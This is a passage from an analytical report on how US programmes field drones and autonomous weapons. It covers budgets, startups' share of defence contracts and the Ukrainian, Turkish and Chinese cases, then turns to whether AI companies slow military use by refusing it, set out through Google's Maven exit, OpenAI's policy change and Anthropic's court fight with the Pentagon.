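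Rivalry inside the Pentagon also slowed the programme. DIU led it, but every armed service had to contribute, and one industry source told the newspaper that some services disliked DIU. Hegseth's single manager for unmanned systems takes some authority away from the services, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

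### A request 240 times larger

The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation within Special Operations Command. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The increase would apparently be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

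Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon used reconciliation for one-time increases and for fast-changing technology, because it gives the department more time to decide how to spend the money.

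Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gave a breakdown of the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9bn |
| Defences against drones | $14.4bn |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5bn |
| Collaborative autonomy, meaning machines that work together | $4.5bn |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3bn |

Collaborative autonomy accounts for about 8% of the total. More than half would go to logistics and to defences against drones, so the total is a poor measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets.

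Congress has so far shown little willingness to provide the full amount. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). President Trump had called for the bill again a week earlier, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

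The Senate Appropriations Committee offered an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the ordinary budget (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*). That is about 5% of the request, but 13 times what the group received in 2026. The Pentagon could also move money from other programmes. In June, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of buying fewer traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

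Officials justify these plans by pointing to wars. In an interview with DefenseScoop (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps to draw up the budget, cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with other drones cheaply and in large numbers. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt. He wants the command to start work by October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

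Officials might cite Ukraine whatever their real reasons were, so investors' behaviour is better evidence. In CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), Mela Louise Norman, a partner in a venture firm, writes that funding early-stage companies is a "largely solved" problem, and that the difficulty comes later, when a company needs $100 million or more for a factory. Investors will provide that money only if they can see a funded government programme ahead, so Norman calls stopgap budgets potentially "lethal" to such companies. Norman has an interest in asking for larger government commitments, but on this account Congress largely decides whether privately funded prototypes go into production.

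### Large orders of simple drones

The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, buys cheap one-way attack drones through a series of trials called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the competing drones, and the Pentagon then orders from the companies that did best. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

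In the first Gauntlet, held in early 2026, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres, but the Pentagon still ordered about 30,000 drones. In the second, roughly six months later, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. The comparison isn't exact, because the second trial tested only 11 of its 23 models at that range. Still, the promise of orders for tens of thousands of drones seems to have produced better ones quickly, which fits the demand explanation.

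The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. Together with the first order, that would bring the total to 90,000, or 45% of the target, with two main rounds left. Hegseth has publicly cited much larger numbers. In October he spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, as Oliverio reported.

These purchases provide very little evidence about autonomy. The published rankings cover two missions, deep strike and close-quarters battle, and do not show which drones can select a target. A drone counts towards the 200,000 whether an operator steers it all the way to the target or it searches alone.

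The figure for deliveries to the Middle East also needs careful reading, because most of the systems were defences against drones. The Pentagon said it had sent Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone" systems in 2026 at a cost of about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines. The first American squadron of one-way attack drones had reached the region in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The squadron flies LUCAS, a cheap drone modelled on Iran's Shahed.

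Central Command therefore received more attack drones in under a year than Replicator, which was meant mainly for the Pacific, had fielded drones of every kind in two years. The United States was fighting in Central Command's region but only preparing to fight in the Pacific. War is probably not the whole explanation, because the later deliveries may have benefited from contracts and factories that Replicator helped to start. Still, the difference is in the direction that the demand view predicts.

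| Programme | Target | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline, with thousands more on contract |
| Drone Dominance | Over 200,000 by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered and 60,000 more planned |
| Drone wingmen | 500 by 2032 | First aircraft leaving the production lines |
| Massed Modular Aircraft, to replace the Reaper drone | 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032 | In development |
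| Cheap cruise missiles | "Tens of thousands" by 2030 | Production due to start |

### Two companies build a drone wingman

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are unmanned jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, scout ahead, carry weapons and draw enemy fire. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous and expects one pilot to command several. The programme offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between a venture-backed startup and an older company without venture capital, because both worked on it at the same time.

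In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes, passing over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. General Atomics is privately owned and has made military drones since the 1990s. Its prototype first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's flew at the end of October. Both companies won production contracts on 17 June 2026, months ahead of schedule, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*.

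Anduril describes the 26 months from prototype award to production contract as the fastest such path for a fighter in more than 50 years. General Atomics took the same time and flew first. The speed therefore seems to have come from conditions the two companies shared, such as the Air Force's timetable, steady funding and the decision to keep two suppliers competing. Anduril's presence may have pushed General Atomics to work faster, and two companies are a very small sample. But there is no sign in the programme that venture backing by itself made an aircraft arrive sooner.

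Both companies had a product before the production requirement existed, but the Air Force, their future customer, had paid for part of it. Anduril acquired its aircraft in 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, which had developed it with Air Force research money as a mock opponent for training pilots. General Atomics drew on a drone it had built for the Air Force's research laboratory.

Anduril's factory is the best evidence here that private investors have paid for production capacity ahead of demand. The company says its line can already build up to 150 aircraft a year. At that rate, it could supply all 500 planned for 2032 in three years and four months, without General Atomics building any. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reported that the Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to begin buying the aircraft in 2027. At the expected price of about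 $30 million each, that would buy 33. Officials say the real price is lower, but each aircraft would have to cost less than $7 million for the request to cover a full year of Anduril's production. Investors have made faster production possible, but for now the budget limits how much of that capacity is used.

The Air Force also bought the software that flies the aircraft separately from the aircraft, choosing six suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The government owns the standard the software has to follow. The aircraft and the ability to attack autonomously may therefore be fielded at different times.

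### The share of contracts that startups win

Venture-backed companies receive a very small part of American defence spending. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, publishes an annual list of 100 leading national security companies with private investors. These companies received 0.5% of the Pentagon's contract obligations last year, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026).

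The same list also yields a higher estimate. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026) put federal obligations to these companies at $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, up 22% in a year. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) described $97 billion as nearly a quarter of the Army, Navy and Air Force's contracts, which implies a total of about $400 billion. The companies' share of that total would be 1.1%. However, the $4.3 billion includes money from civilian agencies, and the list features Blue Origin, a rocket company with large NASA contracts. This may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

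Earlier counts are in the same range. Startups won 1% of $411 billion in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2023, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DOD Spending Shows Preference for Traditional Contractors*. The trend depends heavily on whether SpaceX is included. Pentagon spending on the other 99 companies on the list rose from $856 million in 2023 to nearly $2 billion in 2024, Defense Daily reported. If the total stayed flat and the startups' revenue kept growing by 22% a year, they would need almost 12 years to raise their share from 0.5% to 5%.

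One large contract could change that more quickly. Anduril's recent ten-year contract is for over $20 billion in products and services, according to The Washington Times. Spread evenly, that would give one company about $2 billion a year, or about 0.5% of current contract spending.

Startups with 1% of all contracts could still supply a large share of autonomous systems, because the $400 billion total includes ships, fuel, maintenance and much else that they hardly sell. Nobody publishes a total for autonomous weapons alone, but individual programmes give an idea. A venture-backed company is building one of the two drone wingmen, and two of the six software suppliers, Anduril and Shield AI, have venture investors. Neros, another venture-backed startup, came first in the close-quarters trial of the second Gauntlet and third in deep strike. These examples do not show how the money is divided,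 and the Air Force did not disclose the size of its June orders. Startups nevertheless appear to be far more important in this field than in defence as a whole.

Investors are also putting more into these companies than the companies earn from the government. CNAS puts venture investment in defence and dual-use firms at roughly $40 billion in 2025, about nine times the $4.3 billion in federal obligations. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the gap supports one part of Schwarz's argument, that private money is paying for products governments have not yet agreed to buy.

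### Failures in testing and combat

Anduril's recent record shows that a well-funded company can still struggle to build dependable weapons. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software had stopped responding to commands during a Navy exercise off California that May. In August 2025 an Anduril interceptor started a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

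Anduril replied that a company which develops weapons quickly should expect failures in testing, and that it learns from them. This is a fair defence of the boats and the interceptor, since tests are meant to find faults before a weapon is used in war, but a weaker defence of the Altius, which had already reached soldiers.

Several of the failures in Replicator, the Navy exercise and the first Gauntlet were in basic functions, such as flying far enough, obeying a command and exchanging data with another company's machine. Better image recognition will not turn a weapon that fails at these into a useful autonomous weapon. Such weapons need test flights however much money is available, although more money can pay for more of them.

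This limit on speed is temporary. The improvement between the two Gauntlets took about half a year. Technical trouble is therefore a good explanation of why the Pentagon missed a deadline in 2025, but it gives little reason to expect slow fielding in 2028.

### How Ukraine buys and changes its drones

Ukraine comes closest to showing the effect of demand alone. It has been fighting for its survival since February 2022 with few soldiers and, at first, hardly any venture capital. The government buys most of the drones, volunteer charities buy some, and since 2024 Denmark and other allies have paid Ukrainian factories directly to make weapons for Ukraine's army. Brave1, a state organisation founded in 2023, gives startups grants and helps them test products with military units. In 2024 investors put tens of millions of dollars into Ukrainian defence startups and billions into American ones.

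Ukrainian soldiers have unusual influence over what factories make. Under a government scheme, drone units earn points for strikes confirmed on video, with more points for a tank than for a damaged truck. They spend the points on equipment in an online market run by Brave1. A manufacturer whose drones miss will lose customers quickly, even if no official changes a requirement. However, the scheme may not always reward what matters most in the war.

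Drone designs change faster than peacetime procurement could follow. When one side finds a radio frequency that works, the other starts jamming it, and manufacturers change the radio, antenna or software within weeks. Russia began using drones with fibre-optic cables in significant numbers in 2024, and within about a year both armies were using them widely. Private companies did most of the engineering on the Ukrainian side, but they were responding to reports from the front, and many began with donations, state orders or their founders' own money.

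Terminal guidance spread more slowly than this pace suggests. In her CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it produced that year. The share has probably risen since. In July 2025 Auterion, a venture-backed company with offices in the United States and Germany, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million.

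The low figure is surprising because the benefit appears so large. Bondar reported that guidance that no longer depends on the radio link raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These estimates come from people who make and use the drones rather than from controlled trials, but they can be used to calculate what a kit would be worth.

Suppose a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p* without the kit and *q* with it. An army without kits spends an average of *c*/*p* on each hit. With a kit that costs *m*, it spends (*c* + *m*)/*q*. The kit saves money when *m* is less than *c*(*q*/*p* − 1). If a kit raises a $500 drone's chance of a hit from 15% to 75%, it saves money at any price below $2,000. Auterion's contract works out at about $1,500 a kit, which is below that threshold.

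The kit is worth less where jamming is light. If the operator would hit 40% of the time without help, the kit is worth buying only below about $440, so a unit would do better to spend the $1,500 on three more ordinary drones. Kits also needed scarce processors and cameras, the software had to work on blurred, low-quality video, and fibre-optic drones offered another way around the jamming. Even an army at war, which has strong reasons to move quickly, buys autonomy only where it is better than the alternatives.

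Software that chooses the target is rarer still. Bondar found that Ukrainian systems could recognise and follow possible targets, but people generally decided whether to attack. The reported attack near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 remains unconfirmed. Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that war speeds up the fielding of drones, and good evidence that it does the same for terminal guidance. So far, there is evidence only of experiments with machines that select their own targets.

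Private investment still had an effect in Ukraine, though it came later than demand. Auterion could offer 33,000 kits partly because investors had already paid to develop its software, and the Pentagon then paid for the kits because of the war. It is hard to separate the contributions of the investors, the Pentagon and the war. The order also did not guarantee Auterion success elsewhere, since its American arm took part in the deep-strike trial of the second Gauntlet but did not make the leaderboard.

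### Turkey and China

Turkey became a major drone power with little help from venture capital. Its army wanted armed drones for its long conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), but the United States would not sell them to Turkey. The family-owned company Baykar developed the Bayraktar TB2, which the Turkish state bought and used in combat before exports made the company rich. The TB2 is remotely piloted, so this case is evidence about drones rather than autonomous weapons.

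The Kargu-2 is a more relevant case because its manufacturer, STM, belongs to Turkey's state-controlled defence industry and had no venture investors. The disputed attacks in Libya took place in 2020, before most of the investment described earlier. Whatever mode the drones were in during those attacks, STM had already sold a small drone that could recognise and attack targets. Venture capital is therefore not necessary for such a weapon to reach the battlefield.

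China is a less clear comparison because public and private money are hard to separate there. Large state-owned groups make most of its military aircraft, including several of the drone wingmen it displayed at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. But state-backed funds also invest in private technology companies, much as venture firms do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contracts in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). It found that most organisations that won multiple contracts were newer suppliers without declared state ownership, although state-owned groups and research institutes remained the leading contractors.

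China paraded its uncrewed wingmen, which it had financed differently from the American ones, within weeks of the first American flight. The parade is weak evidence that China has fielded them, because an aircraft on a lorry may be a working weapon or a model. The timing suggests that competition between the two countries pushed both to develop similar aircraft. It cannot show whether American investors sped up the American aircraft, or whether China would have moved more slowly if it had not been watching Anduril.

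### Predictions the data can and cannot decide

The demand explanation fits the evidence on fielding better. American forces received more attack drones where there was a war, Ukraine built a very large drone industry before investors put in much money, and Turkey fielded the Kargu-2 without such investors. In the United States, the lack of a budget can hold back weapons that companies are ready to make.

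The investors' explanation fits the evidence on development better. Private investors have paid for software, prototypes and Anduril's spare factory capacity ahead of firm orders. If Congress suddenly provided the money, or a war began in the Pacific, the United States could probably field drone wingmen sooner because of that investment. The investment's effect would then appear all at once, and people might attribute it entirely to the war.

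No comparison so far supports the stronger prediction that venture-backed weapons reach units faster than others. The drone wingmen suggest no difference, Replicator's problems came partly from the choice of immature companies, and AV had a weapon in combat before many of its younger rivals had finished theirs. A better test would record, for every autonomous system that armed forces ordered over ten years, when someone first asked for it, who paid for the prototype and when a unit received it. It would have to include failed systems, because a list of famous startups leaves out the companies that never delivered.

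Governments publish how many drones they want to buy, and sometimes how many they have received. But they don't publish the figures that matter most for regulation, which are how many of those drones can select a target and how often soldiers let them. Very few or a great many of the 200,000 drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme could be autonomous weapons, depending on software that the Pentagon may not yet have chosen.

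## Whether a company can slow military use by refusing

Some companies have refused to let armed forces use their software for particular purposes. Google withdrew from a Pentagon AI project in 2018, and in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its Claude models. A refusal should slow autonomous weapons down if companies set the pace, but it mainly changes who gets the contract if the Pentagon can easily buy from another supplier.

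### Expertise and control

Governments want to use private companies' expertise in military AI and to control what those companies develop and who gets it. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a government cannot maximise both expertise and control. A company under few restrictions innovates faster, but it may sell to a rival or decline to build what the government needs. Strict rules reduce those risks but make the company less inventive or less willing to help.

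The two political scientists describe four ways a government can handle this. Under collaborative capacity-building, it pools money and staff with companies so that both gain from continuing to cooperate. Under soft regulation, it leaves companies largely alone and encourages voluntary codes. Under centralised capacity-building, it develops its own expertise so that no single company is indispensable. Under hard regulation, it still relies on companies but binds them with detailed rules, inspections and penalties.

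When a state chooses between private expertise and control, fast technological change makes expertise more valuable, and intense rivalry with other states makes control more valuable. Johansen and Kruck apply this argument to American policy on autonomous weapons since the 1990s.

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main approach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | Joint research with companies and universities |
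| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | Prize contests for driverless vehicles, company codes of ethics |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | A joint AI centre inside the Pentagon |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Lists of approved drones, bans on Chinese ones |

They measure rivalry partly by military spending. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, but only 3.7 times as much by 2015. They measure technological change mainly by computing power and patents, and the number of AI patents rose by 62.7% between 2021 and 2022. They also show that the shifts do not follow elections. Soft regulation, for example, continued from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's first term.

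The theory fits the history well, but each of its four combinations has only one period as a case. The periods also overlap. Johansen and Kruck count the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office (2015) and its Defense Innovation Board (2016) as soft regulation, although centralised capacity-building was supposedly taking over by then.

The theory implies that a company can influence a government only while the government would struggle to do without it. It also implies that a government facing both fast change and a strong rival will try to bind a reluctant supplier rather than accept its terms. The Pentagon did roughly that to Anthropic a few months after the paper came out in October 2025.

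### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google supplied some of the image recognition. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested and the company withdrew, as Al Majalla's *Why the Pentagon is turning to AI startups* recounts. Google also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

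Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, which ran until March 2019, so the Pentagon had about nine months to make other arrangements. Palantir took over much of the work, and in May 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the original project. The system became a programme of record in March 2026, almost eight years after the protest. Google's departure probably explains little of that time, because Palantir was working on Maven by the end of 2019.

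Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. The company said that technology firms and governments should work together to develop AI responsibly and strengthen national security. Al Majalla links the industry's wider change of attitude to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the high cost of AI research, which made military contracts more attractive. The AI laboratories' need for money was similar to the investor pressure on defence startups.

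In 2018, Maven's software marked objects for analysts to check. It was not an autonomous weapon, so the case is better evidence about military AI in general than about autonomous weapons. Google says it kept its own technology out of weapons work for several years, but it did not stop Maven.

### OpenAI drops its ban

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company narrowed the ban to using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. Al Majalla describes a system in which a language model turns commands in ordinary language into instructions for a swarm of small drones.

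Anduril had already tested language models for this purpose before OpenAI joined. It used open-source models, which anyone can download, so no laboratory's refusal could have prevented the tests. Anduril hoped OpenAI's technology would help its drones detect and respond to threats better, so a refusal by OpenAI might have delayed the system or made it worse.

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. With four laboratories under contract for broadly similar work, the Pentagon had alternatives if one disagreed with it.

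### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic case. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits were in force when the company won its contract in July 2025.

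That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all Pentagon contracts for AI.

At a meeting on 24 February with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

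Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

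Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the other model-makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. "All lawful use" can include autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them. The Pentagon can also change Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, without asking its suppliers.

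### The arguments on each side

The government's case is partly about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which belongs to the president and the commanders who answer to him. Johansen and Kruck share some of this concern, warning that heavy reliance on private experts gives power to people nobody elected. Even when a company has good reasons, selling to the armed forces on its own terms can limit what an elected government does.

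The government also feared that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. He later said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If his account is accurate, the procedure would be hard to use in combat.

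Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to any particular operation. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

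Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, which contradicted the government's claim about sabotage in mid-operation. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, but the lawyers said AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials can't check them the way they check hardware.

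That is a reasonable worry about all large AI models. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals, so the only difference between them was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

Anthropic's lack of access also weakens its own position. Its limits were promises in a contract, and they worked only if the Pentagon chose to honour them, because the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a breach.

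NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. On that account, the dispute was over who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon later wanted them.

### Two courts disagree

Each designation rested on a different law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

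| Law | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military information systems | Federal district court, San Francisco | For Anthropic, 27 August | Overturns this designation, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors and most agencies' orders to stop using Claude |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Federal appeals court, Washington | For the government, 2–1, 25 September | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain |

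In March, Lin had already suspended the measures challenged in her court. In August she ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that they had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin thought this was inconsistent with treating the company as a threat. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but said it could not punish Anthropic in this way.

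The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to pause the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

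Those two judges formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Neither court had to decide whether a machine should be allowed to select targets.

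On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop.

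The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

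### How quickly the Pentagon could replace Claude

The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours, but signing a deal is much quicker than replacing software that people already use. Officials gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline is a rough measure of how long they thought the change would take, though it may also reflect caution or politics.

Replacement was fastest where staff used Claude as a general assistant. The Treasury removed it within about a week of Trump's order. One of Anthropic's partners, which had a contract with the company worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Replacement was harder for contractors that had built Claude into their products. Their trade associations told Lin's court that some contractors would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

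A company's AI is probably slowest to replace in classified work. Vincent reported that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's vetting for Top Secret work had taken 18 months, so a rival without that clearance could not replace it quickly.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that Claude was hard to replace, since a government has little reason to compel a supplier it can easily do without. In April, after the designation, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy it. A company with an advanced model can therefore stay in demand after a public break with the government, at least for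 uses both sides accept.

The court orders make it hard to tell how long a full replacement would have taken. From late March, Lin's injunction suspended the government-wide ban and one of the two designations. It left the Pentagon free to change suppliers but removed some of the pressure to do so by a fixed date.

A refusal is much less likely to stop a project when several laboratories could do the work. Suppose each laboratory has a 50% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If only one can do the job, the project stops half the time. If four can do it, the project stops only when all four refuse, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

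In practice, companies' decisions to refuse influence one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which shows that objections can spread between companies. But each refusal also leaves a larger share of the work for any company that accepts, and both OpenAI and Google had accepted the Pentagon's standard.

When a substitute exists, a company's refusal delays military use by roughly the time needed to switch. A six-month delay would be about a quarter of the two years that usually pass between an armed service requesting money and receiving it. Six months could matter a great deal in a war, but in a peacetime programme a late budget could easily cause a longer delay.

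### Whether autonomous weapons need language models

Most of the weapons described so far do not need a large language model. Homing in on a radar or tracking a vehicle in an image takes a much smaller program, so Anthropic could withdraw Claude from every Pentagon system without grounding the Harpy or a drone with terminal guidance.

The largest language models are also badly suited to the last part of an attack. They run in data centres, so a drone would have to send its images over a radio link and wait for a reply. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would fly about 56 metres during a two-second wait, and if jamming cut the link, it would get no reply. Smaller models can run on the drone itself, but some are open-source, and a company cannot easily withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

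Language models are more useful in a headquarters. A model that assigned targets and ordered attacks there without an operator could count as part of an autonomous weapon under the broad definition that CSIS favours. Anthropic's limit would matter most in that role, but four laboratories already sell models that could compete for the work.

Engineers can also use language models to write weapons software, and even the government's measures against Anthropic did not clearly prevent this. Justice Department lawyers said the designation under the first law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A general-purpose coding tool may therefore contribute to weapons that its maker would refuse to operate.

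A refusal by the companies that make guidance software would affect autonomous weapons more directly. But defence startups such as Anduril and Shield AI depend on military customers, so they have much less reason to refuse than a laboratory with a large civilian business. The Air Force also chose six suppliers for the software that flies its drone wingmen, so it would still have five if one withdrew.

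### When another company takes the work

A company that refuses still controls what its own product does, which may be enough for its managers and staff. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build a weapon need not show that refusing will prevent it. Anthropic argued more narrowly that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous attacks. If that is true, withholding Claude prevents the mistakes it would have made, even if a rival takes the contract. But there is no overall benefit if the rival's product is equally unreliable, and the refusal makes things worse if that product is less reliable.

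Before the break, Anthropic had influence because it was a supplier. Its two limits remained in the Pentagon's terms for about two years while officials gave Claude good reviews. A company that sells with conditions may therefore restrain its customer more than one that refuses to sell, provided the customer values the product and follows the conditions. The Pentagon valued Claude for a time, but nobody outside the government could check whether it followed the conditions.

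The dispute also made emails, draft positions and the Pentagon's four-page justification public as part of a court record, and voters and legislators learned that contracts were settling questions that Congress had not settled. So far the private limits have bound only the company that wrote them. If Congress responded with rules on autonomous weapons, those rules would bind every supplier, and the Pentagon could no longer avoid the limits by changing companies.

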